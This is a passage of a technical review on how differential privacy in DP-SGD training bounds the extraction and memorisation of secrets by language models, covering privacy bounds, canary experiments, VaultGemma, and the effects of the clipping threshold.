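The second copy makes the bound about 3,000 times larger. With three copies, $\delta_k$ alone exceeds 1, so the conversion gives no useful bound for any secret, even a string of a hundred random digits.

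With a smaller privacy budget, text can be repeated more times before the guarantee stops limiting extraction. VaultGemma's guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ per sequence. For a nine-digit number that appears in seven sequences, the upper bound on the probability of extraction is about 0.001. The bound rises to 0.49 at ten sequences, and at eleven it exceeds 1 and no longer limits extraction.

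The choice of privacy unit therefore matters a lot for personal details. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who wrote two hundred of the emails in a dataset, included their phone number in every signature. If the unit is one email, $\varepsilon = 8$ provides no useful limit on extracting the number. To keep the $e^{k\varepsilon}\kappa$ part of the bound below 1% for a random nine-digit number, $\varepsilon$ per email would have to be at most about 0.08. Removing duplicate emails wouldn't help much, because the emails differ even though the signature is the same.

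If the unit is the person, all two hundred emails count as one record and the bound is again $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$. Training must then clip each person's total contribution to $C$, so a prolific writer has less influence on the model. A person-level guarantee still doesn't cover copies in other people's records, such as a colleague's reply that quotes the signature. A model could learn the number from that reply even if it were trained without the original writer's emails.

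The bounds in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) apply to whichever unit the training protects, but only if the secrets in different units are independent. Related records can together reveal more about one person than the guarantee for a single unit allows.

### How random does a secret have to be?

The basic bound can't be improved for private methods in general. Che and colleagues prove this by constructing procedures that reach it. A simple case with $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 0$ publishes a single four-digit number:

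- If the record is in the dataset, publish its code with probability 0.298, and otherwise a random number.
- If the record is absent, always publish a random number.

The true code is about 2,981 times as likely to appear when the record is present, which is the largest ratio that $\varepsilon = 8$ allows. Every other number becomes only slightly less likely. This procedure satisfies the privacy definition and still reveals the code 30% of the time.

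Che and colleagues also turn the bound into a test of how unpredictable a secret must be. Its min-entropy $H$ is the number of bits $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of its most likely value. Four random digits have 13.3 bits and nine have 29.9. An attacker with $m$ guesses succeeds with probability at most $\tau$ if

$$H \ge \varepsilon\log_2 e + \log_2\frac{m}{\tau}.$$

Each unit of $\varepsilon$ thus uses up about 1.44 bits of the secret's unpredictability. For $\varepsilon = 8$, one guess and a tolerated risk of 1%, the secret needs 18.2 bits, which takes at least six random digits. Allowing a thousand guesses raises the requirement by 10 bits.

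For uniformly random secrets and $\tau$ up to one half, the condition is exact, meaning that if it is not met, some private procedure leaks more than $\tau$. For other secrets, it is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. The formula assumes $\delta = 0$. A $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ hardly changes the result for one copy, but with two copies the group $\delta$ is 3%, so no amount of randomness brings the bound down to 1%.

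The same condition determines which canaries can test a privacy claim. Che and colleagues released noisy counts of possible secrets at $\varepsilon = 1$ and gave an attacker four guesses. When the canary came from a very uneven distribution, with 2.5 bits of min-entropy, the attacker recovered it 41% of the time, but guessing the four most likely values without any data would have succeeded 35.5% of the time. The attacker recovered a random 10-bit canary from the same release about 1% of the time.

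Natural-language canaries have the same problem. In tests with Pythia-410m, a 410-million-parameter language model, Che and colleagues set the threshold at 9.09 bits. Guessing without the fine-tuned model reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below the threshold and none of the 39 above it.

### Tighter bounds for DP-SGD

DP-SGD limits training-data reconstruction more strongly than its $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ alone imply. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) calculates this limit directly from the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps. It compares pure noise with noise shifted by the record's gradient in a random subset of steps. It then considers all events with probability at most $\kappa$ under pure noise and finds the one that is most likely under the shifted noise.

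When every record enters every batch, the result has a simple form:

$$\Pr[\text{extraction}] \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \mu\big), \qquad \mu = \frac{\sqrt T}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $x$. A secret in $k$ records can shift the gradient sum $k$ times as far, so $\mu$ becomes $k\mu$.

One hundred such steps with a noise multiplier of 6 give $\mu = 1.67$, which corresponds to $\varepsilon \approx 8$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The table compares the two bounds for that run.

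| Secret | Bound from epsilon and delta | Bound from the noise itself |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits, one copy | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Nine digits, one copy | 0.000013 | 0.000007 |
| Nine digits, two copies | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Nine digits, three copies | none | 0.16 |

Describing the whole run with one pair of numbers is therefore part of the reason no bound remains at three copies. Four copies still raise the second bound to about 0.75, so a more careful calculation delays the problem but does not remove it.

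The value of $\varepsilon$ doesn't fully determine the risk of extraction. Hayes and colleagues considered an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, knows all the other records, and has narrowed the missing one down to ten candidates. They fixed the guarantee at $(4, 10^{-5})$, the number of steps at 100, and $C$ at 1. With a sampling rate of 0.01, their bound on the probability of picking the right candidate was about 0.20, and their best measured success rate was 0.15. With a sampling rate of 0.99, the bound was 0.35 and the best success rate was 0.32. The basic bound is useless in both cases because $e^4 \times 0.1$ is more than 1.

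These bounds don't depend on $C$ either, but $C$ can affect how close an attack comes to them. The calculation assumes that the record's gradient has length $C$ whenever the record enters a batch. In a test on handwritten digits, Hayes and colleagues found that measured success matched the bound at $C = 0.1$, where clipping shortened every gradient. At $C = 1$, many gradients were shorter than the threshold, and success fell below the bound. Because the noise was scaled to $C$, it hid these shorter gradients better than the guarantee required.

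Swanberg and colleagues give another tighter bound, for guarantees in which neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record. With $\delta = 0$, it is

$$\Pr[\text{extraction}] \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/\kappa}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 8$, this limits the probability of extracting a four-digit code to 0.23. If 1,000 records each contain an independent random four-digit code, the attacker can expect to recover at most about 230. But the 0.23 limit doesn't apply to a DP-SGD run with a stated $\varepsilon$ of 8, because replacing a record means removing one and adding another, which can double DP-SGD's $\varepsilon$.

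All these attackers know a great deal. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings et al., 2024) extends the reconstruction bounds to an attacker who is uncertain about the data distribution. A real attacker who has only the finished model and little background knowledge may be much less successful than any of the bounds allow.

### Memorisation and extraction can come apart

A privacy budget can provide a strong limit on extraction while hardly limiting memorisation. If performance is scored from 0 to 1, Che and colleagues show that differential privacy with $\delta = 0$ limits Feldman's with-and-without measure of memorisation to

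$$\tanh(\varepsilon/2) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

This is 0.46 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.999 at $\varepsilon = 8$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the guarantee therefore allows almost complete memorisation by this measure, even though it makes nine random digits very hard to extract. A random guess at the digits has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, and a factor of $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ raises that to only about three in a million.

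Che and colleagues also use two constructed models to prove that, without a privacy guarantee, a low value of either measure doesn't imply a low value of the other. This result applies when memorisation is judged from the model's predictions along the record's own text, as it is in the usual loss-based scores.

The first model memorises a secret without making it extractable. At each position, it divides the probability equally between the true token and some decoys, and it does the same after every decoy. With one decoy per position, each true token has a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.7. A model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8. The low loss makes the record look thoroughly memorised, but a 20-token secret is one of about a million equally likely strings.

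The second makes a secret extractable without any sign of memorisation on the record itself. The model's predictions along the record's text stay exactly the same, so every score based on them does too, but an unrelated prompt makes the model output the secret every time.

Che and colleagues tested how closely real models could approach these extremes. They trained Pythia-410m to hide each secret among 256 equally likely strings. A loss-based test distinguished the secrets from unseen text perfectly, but a list of 16 guesses contained the right string in only 1 of 16 trials, the rate expected by chance.

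For the opposite case, they fine-tuned two models with about 1.5 billion parameters, without differential privacy. The unrelated prompt recovered at least 98% of the secrets, while the text that preceded them in the record recovered none. The loss-based tests matched the theory less closely. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best standard membership test found only 8% to 23% of secrets one or two tokens long, but 94% to 98% of those 16 tokens long. A stronger test that trains comparison models found them all.

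The second construction requires someone to control the training run, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training hides secrets in this way. It is more relevant to audits, because it shows that a model can pass a test that prompts it with the original text and still reveal the secret in response to a different prompt. The privacy bound covers every possible prompt, so it also limits leaks that such a test would miss.

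### Does indistinguishability prevent extraction?

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) argues that indistinguishability, meaning that nobody can tell whether a record was in the training data, is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing extraction. This seems to conflict with the basic bound.

Their argument depends on the difference between the probability that a model produces a passage and how much training on a record increases that probability. Suppose a model would complete a famous passage correctly 60% of the time if trained without a certain record, and 61% of the time if trained with it. The passage is easy to extract even though the record is hard to detect. Now suppose training on an obscure passage raises its probability from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-20}$. An attacker who already has the passage may be able to detect the change, but nobody will get the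 model to produce the passage by chance.

These examples support the conclusion better than the formal proof does. Liu and colleagues show that an upper limit on extraction can be larger than an upper limit on the attacker's advantage in detecting a record, but this doesn't establish that the actual risk of extraction is larger. A model that ignores the record completely is a clearer example, since it has perfect privacy for that record and may still recite the passage after learning it elsewhere.

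Their alternative is to measure extraction by the expected number of queries it takes. A model's interface is $(l, b)$-inextractable if getting it to output any protected string of at least $l$ tokens takes an expected $2^b$ queries or more. With $b = 20$, that is about a million queries. The most easily extracted string determines $b$, so $b$ is zero if the model outputs even one protected passage on the first query.

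To estimate $b$, Liu and colleagues rank all possible next tokens at each position by probability. If the true token has rank $r$, they assume the best output settings could give it a probability of up to $1/r$. A four-token string with ranks 1, 1, 2 and 4 could then appear once in eight attempts, so $b = 3$. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because a real attacker wouldn't know the ranks and so couldn't choose the best settings.

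An attacker who will accept any protected string also needs fewer queries. With a million protected strings, $b$ could drop by about 20, so a model with $b = 30$ for each string might reveal one of them after roughly a thousand queries.

### How the two results fit together

The basic bound already contains the distinction that Liu and colleagues draw. Differential privacy limits, through $e^{\varepsilon}$ and $\delta$, how much a record can raise the chance of extraction from its baseline, $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is large, the bound can be close to 1 even though the guarantee holds.

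Che and colleagues use this to identify when privacy fails to prevent extraction. At $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 0$, a private procedure can reveal a secret more than 1% of the time only if someone could have guessed that secret with a probability above one in 298,000. Famous passages and common passwords meet this condition, but a random nine-digit number in one record doesn't.

Che and colleagues allow unlimited prompts but only $m$ final guesses, while Liu and colleagues count every query and treat any appearance of the protected string as a success. If each query produces one candidate, we can convert between the two counts by setting $m$ to the number of queries. At $\varepsilon = 8$, an attacker would then need about 168,000 queries for an even chance of seeing a secret made of nine random digits. This figure is an average over possible secrets, whereas $b$ depends on the most extractable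 string in a particular model.

Which measure is more useful depends on the harm. For a private phone number, the main concern is how much the model adds to what an outsider already knows, and differential privacy sets a limit on that before training. For a copyrighted book, reciting the text may be a problem even if the model could have learned it from many other sources. A count of queries addresses this problem, but only after training and only for texts on the protected list. Differential privacy doesn't address it, because it limits the influence of a single copy.

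In practice, $\kappa$ is the hardest quantity to establish. It is known exactly for a randomly generated canary, but for a sentence in a medical note it depends on what the attacker knows about the patient, the hospital and the way doctors write. A language model that never saw the note can provide an estimate, but an attacker with better background knowledge could have a much higher $\kappa$, which would raise the bound.

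## How much text can be extracted from privately trained models?

Attacks on language models trained with DP-SGD rarely recover planted secrets, even when the secrets are repeated so often, or epsilon is so large, that the formal bound on extraction is useless. Attackers mostly recover text that appears on many web pages, or names that a model can guess without the private data. Private models also learn less overall, which explains part of why attacks recover so little, but probably not all of it.

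### Early canary tests

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues also tested DP-SGD on small networks. After ordinary training, the canary had an exposure of about 31, high enough for it to be extracted. With DP-SGD, its exposure stayed below 4, even in a run with so little noise that epsilon was about a billion. Li and colleagues later planted canaries in GPT-2's fine-tuning data and also found much lower exposure with DP-SGD.

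Personal details in real text were harder to protect. Lukas and co-authors (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 models with a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = 8$ per sentence, and their attack still recovered about 3% of the personal details. One likely reason is that a name can appear in many sentences.

Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022) tested much heavier repetition in *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models*. They wrote 50 sentences that each ended in two sensitive words, such as "fix pricing", and planted them among Reddit posts. Each planted training example repeated its sentence four times. They fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million parameters, and checked whether it would supply the last two words.

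| Training examples per canary | Privacy | Canaries completed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | None | 0 of 50 |
| 64 | None | 6 of 50 |
| 128 | None | 25 of 50 |
| 256 | None | 50 of 50 |
| 256 | $\varepsilon = 8$ | 0 of 50 |

All five runs used the same batch size, so batch size didn't put the private run at a disadvantage. If the privacy unit is one training example, the guarantee for 256 examples together has an epsilon of 2,048, which puts no limit on extraction. The private model still completed none of the canaries, even when the researchers checked its four most likely completions.

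### VaultGemma

VaultGemma's guarantee, $\varepsilon \le 2$ per sequence, covers its pretraining data. Its developers ran the usual extraction test for memorisation on about a million samples of that data, with 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations. *VaultGemma* reports no exact matches and no near matches (those differing by at most 10%). Every non-private Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some of its training data.

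A uniform sample like this consists mostly of text with few copies. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and have only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. When they sampled five outputs per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

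This doesn't conflict with the privacy guarantee, which counts each copy of a sequence as a separate unit. Some of the completed text is also harmless. Examples in *Extracting Memorized Data from a Differentially Private Language Model* (2025), Diwan and Alabi's blog post about the same tests, include a standard iOS code template and a web script tag with a long checksum. Nobody could guess the checksum, so VaultGemma must have learned it, but the tag is public and many websites use it.

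The researchers had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't confirm how often each passage appeared in it. The comparison also can't show how much DP-SGD reduced memorisation, because Gemma 2 2B is twice as large as VaultGemma and Llama was trained on different data.

The two results are still not fully consistent. A million samples of web text and code should include some widely copied boilerplate, so we would expect at least a few exact completions in Google's test.

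Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts such as "You can reach Mark at phone number:", and two of the outputs matched real people's public details. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because the prompts used common names and the researchers had no comparable match rate from a model that had not been trained on the data.

### Privately fine-tuned models

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 1B on six datasets, with one training example as the privacy unit. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, canary exposure was about 1.44, the average expected from a model that had memorised nothing. This average is above the median of 1 because a few unseen strings rank highly by luck.

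The paper concludes that fine-tuning data remains vulnerable to extraction at $\varepsilon = 8$, though it found that LoRA resisted extraction with or without differential privacy. Its findings on prefix tuning, which trains a set of added vectors instead of the model's own weights, are unclear because it calls the method the most vulnerable in one place and the least vulnerable in another.

Most of the benchmark concerns membership inference. The strongest attack compares the target model with a second model, fine-tuned in the same way on other records. The attack's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random unused one, so guessing gives 0.5. For data similar to the pretraining data, the average AUC was 1.00 without private training, 0.78 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 0.64 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For less similar data, the averages were 0.98, 0.73 and 0.61.

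The scores at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ are too high to come from leakage alone. Swapping a training record for an unused one makes two changes to the dataset, so the attack can be right at most $e^{0.2}$ times as often as it is wrong. That limits the average score to about 0.55 if the records were split at random and the attacker has no other clue about the split.

Something else must have raised the scores. The two sets of records may have differed, the comparison model may have trained on the unused records, or the private training may have contained an error. The same problem could have inflated the scores at $\varepsilon = 8$. The benchmark therefore only weakly supports the paper's recommendation to use an epsilon below 0.1.

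Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the pretraining data. After most kinds of private fine-tuning, Pythia 1B could still reproduce more than 460 of the pretraining passages tested.

In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, on 5,000 artificial medical records. They added 100 canary patients, each taking a drug with an invented name, and included between 1 and 64 copies of each canary. They measured the probability the models assigned to the correct drug name when given either the preceding part of the record or a question.

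With DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$ per record, the names remained hard for the model to predict even at 64 copies, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made the frequently repeated names much more predictable. The researchers didn't test whether either model would output the names.

They also tried having another language model rewrite each record before training, instructing it to replace any detail that could identify the patient. This gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than DP-SGD, but it has no formal privacy guarantee and depends on the rewriting model detecting which details are distinctive.

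### Names that a model can already guess

Some apparent leaks don't come from the private data. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on financial texts and German hospital documents. The texts contained names the model didn't need for its task. They gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether its most likely output was that name. For one test on discharge summaries, they also supplied the name's first letter.

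| Data | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial texts | 3,402 names | 3,601 | 3,563 |
| Discharge summaries, first letter given | 25 names | 91 | 30 |
| Pathology reports | 0 names | 0 | 0 |

The original model, which was not fine-tuned on any of these records, got nearly as many names right in the financial texts as the fine-tuned models did. Those texts are synthetic, and a name may be easy to guess if it appears earlier in the passage. Without the first column for comparison, the private model would seem to have leaked more than 3,500 names.

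On the discharge summaries, the original model got 25 names right before fine-tuning. Over several runs, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average to 46, while DP-SGD gave an average of 27. DP-SGD therefore removed nearly 90% of the increase from fine-tuning, though the exact share is uncertain because the ordinary runs varied widely. Szep and colleagues describe the effect as a reduction of only about 40%, which is the drop from 46 to 27.

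They also conclude that DP-SGD protects larger models less well. In their test without the first letter, an 8-billion-parameter model produced 13 correct names after private fine-tuning, the same number as before any fine-tuning. DP-SGD can't remove information that a model has already learned or can infer. Training the model to withhold names reduced the number to zero, but this method has no formal guarantee.

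The privacy unit in these experiments was a single training sample. The hospital data didn't identify which documents belonged to the same patient, so the researchers couldn't test a guarantee for each patient.

### Why is so little extracted when the bound allows so much?

Much of the gap probably comes from the worst-case analysis, which allows for an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, whereas extraction attacks use only the finished model.

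A rough calculation for VaultGemma shows how much this could matter. Dreben points out in *Two numbers from VaultGemma* that Google hasn't published the sampling rate. But the dataset had 13 trillion tokens, and training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, so it used each sequence about four times. With plain gradient steps, one sequence would add at most $4C$ to the gradient sums over the whole run.

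Over 100,000 steps, the noise along any one direction builds up from $0.614\,C$ per step to a standard deviation of

$$0.614\,C \times \sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 194\,C.$$

A sequence would need about 48 copies, all with gradients in the same direction, for its total contribution to match this noise. That would explain why rare text isn't extracted while a script tag found on thousands of websites is. Extraction may begin at a different number of copies, because each update also changes later gradients.

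Weak attacks could also explain some of the zeros. Most of these tests prompt the model with the original preceding text and look at its most likely output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Sleeping Secrets* that a model can memorize more than direct prompting reveals. A non-private GPT-2 model produced 42 of 100 email addresses when prompted directly and 63 after they fine-tuned it on its own guesses. A comparison model that had never seen the addresses produced 13 both before and after the same fine-tuning.

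The experiments didn't include a privately trained model. DP-SGD's guarantee would also cover this attack, because further training without the private data can't weaken the guarantee. But when the formal bound is too loose to be useful, failing to extract text with prompts doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing.

Private models may also leak less because they learned less. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning used batches of 4 and DP-SGD used batches averaging 512. Two passes through the 7,340 records therefore gave about 3,670 updates without privacy and 29 with it. With the same learning rate for both, we would expect the private model to memorise much less even without noise.

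Other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In the DistilGPT2 experiment, DP-SGD raised the loss on new text from 3.50 to 3.78 and eliminated all canary completions. Downey and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network with a strong penalty on large weights. The penalty raised the loss by a similar amount, from 3.90 to 4.14, but the network still completed 47 of the 50 canaries at 256 insertions.

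The two models differed in design and batch size, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would stop ordinary training when the model's loss matches the private model's, then attack both. Noor and colleagues' well-tuned private model gives similar evidence, since it did fairly well at its task and leaked no canaries.

### What zero successes can rule out

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $N$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^N$. Zero successes therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above

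$$1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

This limit is 5.8% for Downey and colleagues' 50 canaries and about three in a million for VaultGemma's million samples. VaultGemma's training data contained nearly 13 billion sequences, so even at that rate, up to about 38,000 of them could be extractable if the sample was representative.

These limits apply only to the attack and the kind of text tested. They also assume independent attempts, but canaries in the same training run share random noise and batch order. If one run in ten memorised far more than the others, testing a single run with 50 canaries would usually miss it.

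Experiments also can't easily confirm that a risk is as low as a formal bound guarantees. For the earlier example of a random nine-digit number in one record, the bound was 0.0013%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 230,000 independent canaries, with none of them extracted.

Dreben suggests that developers publish their memorisation tests before they see the results. This would prevent them from choosing whichever test gave the cleanest result, though it wouldn't make the tests stronger.

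### The cost in accuracy

The cost of DP-SGD varies a lot between tasks, even at similar values of epsilon.

| Model and task | Epsilon | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2, loss on Reddit posts (lower is better) | 8 | 3.50 | 3.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, classifying financial texts | 6 | 87.2% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, writing follow-up plans from discharge summaries (similarity score) | 6 | 0.715 | 0.699 |
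| Llama 3.2 1B, extracting facts from pathology reports (F1 score) | 6 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 1B and VaultGemma, trivia questions | 2 | 39.8% | 11.2% |

The pathology dataset had 2,553 reports, about a tenth as many records as the other two Llama datasets. Private training is harder on a small dataset. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes and found that starting from a larger pretrained model can help.

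Private pretraining reduced performance more. VaultGemma did better than the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on trivia, where GPT-2 scored 6.0%, but worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (39.1% against 47.9%). In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims about science topics were accurate, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Some of this difference may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training methods.

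### Protecting the output instead of the training

Segal and colleagues propose a defence called SCP-Δ$_r$, which fine-tunes two models on separate halves of the private data and combines their predictions for each new token, so that a secret in only one half has little effect on the output. It uses neither gradient clipping nor added noise.

1. Compute each model's probabilities, and divide them by their geometric mean. This gives relative probabilities, which show how strongly the model prefers each token over a typical one.
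2. In each model, keep the relative probabilities of the ten tokens with the most important increases over the original pretrained model. Reset the rest to the original model's values.
3. For each token, take the smaller of the two relative probabilities.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and choose the next token from them.

Suppose the next token is a secret digit. One model has memorised it and gives it a probability of 0.91, while the other gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. Taking the smaller of the two models' ordinary probabilities for each digit and rescaling would still give the secret digit a 53% chance. Using relative probabilities reduces this to 15%, even without step 2.

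Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how far the combined model can raise a token's relative probability above its value in either of the two adjusted models. On a dataset of mathematics abstracts, the limit was a factor of 1.004 or less for 99% of prompts. Converting this limit into one on ordinary probabilities requires another factor, which they expect to be small for most prompts but can't guarantee in advance.

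The protection depends on conditions that DP-SGD doesn't need:

- At least one of the two models must never have trained on the secret or an equivalent text. If an email signature appears in both halves, both models can learn it.
- The attacker may see only the combined output. Someone with the weights of the two models could attack each one separately, so the method doesn't suit models with public weights.
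- The system must run three models for every token.

Unlike DP-SGD's guarantee, this method can tolerate many copies if they are all in the same half. Its developers suggest grouping similar records together for this reason, but haven't tested how well that works.

LLaMA2-7B was fine-tuned for 50 epochs on invented names paired with ten-digit identification numbers. An attacker recovered 73% of the complete numbers from an unprotected model and less than 0.1% from one protected with SCP-Δ$_r$. In a separate five-epoch test, canaries that appeared three times in the training data had an average exposure of 28 without protection and 1.4 with it, the same as for unseen strings.

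The protected model still showed some signs of memorizing ordinary text. When the attacker supplied the start of a mathematics abstract from the training data, the model's most likely next token was correct 46% of the time, compared with 38% for abstracts that an unprotected model hadn't seen. The method didn't reduce accuracy on new abstracts. It predicted 50% of their tokens correctly, compared with 47% for a single unprotected model.

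The main experiments compare SCP-Δ$_r$ with similar output-combining methods but not with DP-SGD, so they don't show whether it leaks less than DP-SGD at the same accuracy. SCP-Δ$_r$ still looks promising for a company that keeps its model behind an interface and can separate related records.

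## At the same privacy budget, does the threshold change what leaks?

At the same privacy budget, changing the threshold probably has little effect on what leaks, as long as the threshold stays low enough to clip nearly every gradient, as it often does in private fine-tuning. With a higher threshold that clips only the tail, the model might leak more from unusual records and less from ordinary ones. The theory of per-record privacy makes this plausible, but the language-model experiments so far don't test it properly.

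### How much leakage varies at one epsilon

Hu and colleagues trained models that leaked very different amounts at the same epsilon. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 33,500 emails from the energy company Enron, and Llama 2 on questions and answers about fictional authors. They kept only the models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the pretrained one.

The Enron secrets were 13 strings, such as an employee's phone and fax numbers. The researchers searched for the shortest prompt that made the model output each string, then divided the string's length by the prompt's. A ratio of 2 means a prompt half as long as the secret was enough. The secret for each of the 52 fictional authors was the genre they wrote in, and a model leaked it if the genre appeared in any of ten sampled answers. The original Llama 2 got 13.5% of the genres right by guessing.

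The range mentioned earlier, from very little leakage to more than 80% at $\varepsilon = 8$, came from author data that had been expanded to four times its original size by paraphrasing. Chance differences between runs can't explain most of this kind of variation. In the GPT-2 experiments at $\varepsilon = 8$, changing the random seed changed the score only about half as much as changing the settings did.

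The secrets also appeared in many records. Each genre appeared in an average of 3.65 records before the paraphrasing, so about 15 afterwards, and the Enron strings appeared in 24 to 925 emails. With one record as the privacy unit, the guarantee covering all 15 copies has an epsilon of 120, which is too large to limit extraction. The training settings could therefore affect leakage substantially.

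To see which settings mattered most, Hu and colleagues fitted a linear regression of leakage on the logarithm of each one.

| Setting | Coefficient, GPT-2 on Enron ($\varepsilon = 4$) | Coefficient, Llama 2 on authors ($\varepsilon = 16$) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.51 | 0.068 |
| Number of steps | 0.37 | 0.048 |
| Batch size | 0.13 | 0.029 |

With natural logarithms, doubling the learning rate raises the Enron ratio by about 0.35 and the share of leaked genres by about 5 percentage points. Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates are also usually recommended for making private models more accurate, so tuning for accuracy alone tends to increase leakage. But doubling the batch size while halving the number of steps uses the same compute and, by this regression, lowers the Enron ratio by about 0.17.

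### Why the threshold seemed not to matter

The regression leaves out the clipping threshold because Hu and colleagues held it fixed, at 0.5 in the Llama 2 runs. They say that varying it within the small range earlier researchers recommended had "minimal impact on utility or empirical privacy". They give no numerical range or results for this claim, so it is weak evidence about thresholds in general.

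The result fits what we would expect if nearly every gradient was longer than $C$ and the researchers used Adam, since $C$ then almost cancels out. With plain gradient steps, a higher $C$ would act like a higher learning rate, which the regression links to more leakage.

The GPT-2 runs seem to have used Adam, judging by Hu and colleagues' numbers, though the paper says only that some experiments did. One of the best GPT-2 settings had 250 steps and a learning rate of 0.003. With plain gradient steps and $C = 0.5$, the clipped gradients could move the weights a total distance of at most 0.375, and the noise would add very little, but the fine-tuned models were about 31 apart on average.

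The result therefore probably applies only to low thresholds. Once $C$ exceeds some of the gradient lengths, it changes the records' relative influence on the model, and no learning rate can undo that.

### Each record has its own epsilon

Because the stated epsilon assumes gradients of length $C$, records with shorter ones have more protection than it promises. If every record enters every batch, we can replace the $\mu = \sqrt T/\sigma$ from the extraction bound with a value for each record:

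$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\|g_{i,t}\|}{C}\Big)^2},$$

where $g_{i,t}$ is the gradient of record $i$ at step $t$. Take the earlier run with 100 steps and a noise multiplier of 6, which has $\varepsilon \approx 8$. A record whose gradient is always half as long as the threshold has an epsilon of about 3.5, and one whose gradient is a tenth as long has about 0.6. For a random four-digit code, halving the gradient lowers the extraction bound from 2% to 0.2%.

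Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) did this accounting for image classifiers, with random sampling included, in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the stated epsilon was 7.8. About 35% of the records reached it, and the best-protected record had an epsilon of 1.0.

They also varied the threshold $C$, setting it as a multiple of the median gradient length at the start of training. Nearly 70% of records reached the worst-case epsilon when $C$ was a tenth of the median, compared with only about 2% when it was 1.5 times the median. Raising the threshold therefore gave most records more protection than the stated epsilon guaranteed, but it did not improve protection for the records with the longest gradients. Accuracy was best with thresholds near the median.

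Records that the model predicted badly tended to have the weakest privacy protection. Pictures of cats, the least accurately classified group, had an average epsilon 44% higher than pictures of cars, the most accurately classified. Unusual text is probably also weakly protected, since it tends to have high loss and large gradients.

The guarantee in this accounting is weaker than ordinary differential privacy because it treats the models at all earlier steps as fixed, whereas DP-SGD produces them at random. *Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes this assumption by averaging the privacy loss over the models that training is likely to reach. Its analysis also accounts for the fact that if many records would change the model in almost the same way, the update is much the same with or without any one of them, even if that record's gradient is as long as the threshold.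 This analysis lowered epsilon more than tenfold for some records.

A record's own epsilon applies to one particular dataset, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can choose the other records. The value also depends on private data, so publishing it could reveal something about the record. Yu and colleagues suggest telling each person only their own value.

### Would a higher threshold leak more of the tail?

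Suppose ordinary records have gradients of length 1, a few unusual ones have gradients of length 40, and the noise multiplier is 1. An engineer changes the clipping threshold, then adjusts the learning rate so that ordinary records move the weights as much as before. Assuming plain gradient steps, the table gives the size of each effect relative to that of an ordinary record.

| Threshold | Ordinary record | Unusual record | Noise in any one direction |
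|---|---|---|---|
| $C = 0.5$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $C = 10$ | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| $C = 40$ | 1 | 40 | 40 |

The unusual record is equally hard to distinguish from the noise in every row, so epsilon stays the same. But the record moves the weights 40 times as far at $C = 40$ as at $C = 0.5$. Extraction may depend on this distance, because the model has to change enough to make the secret its most likely output.

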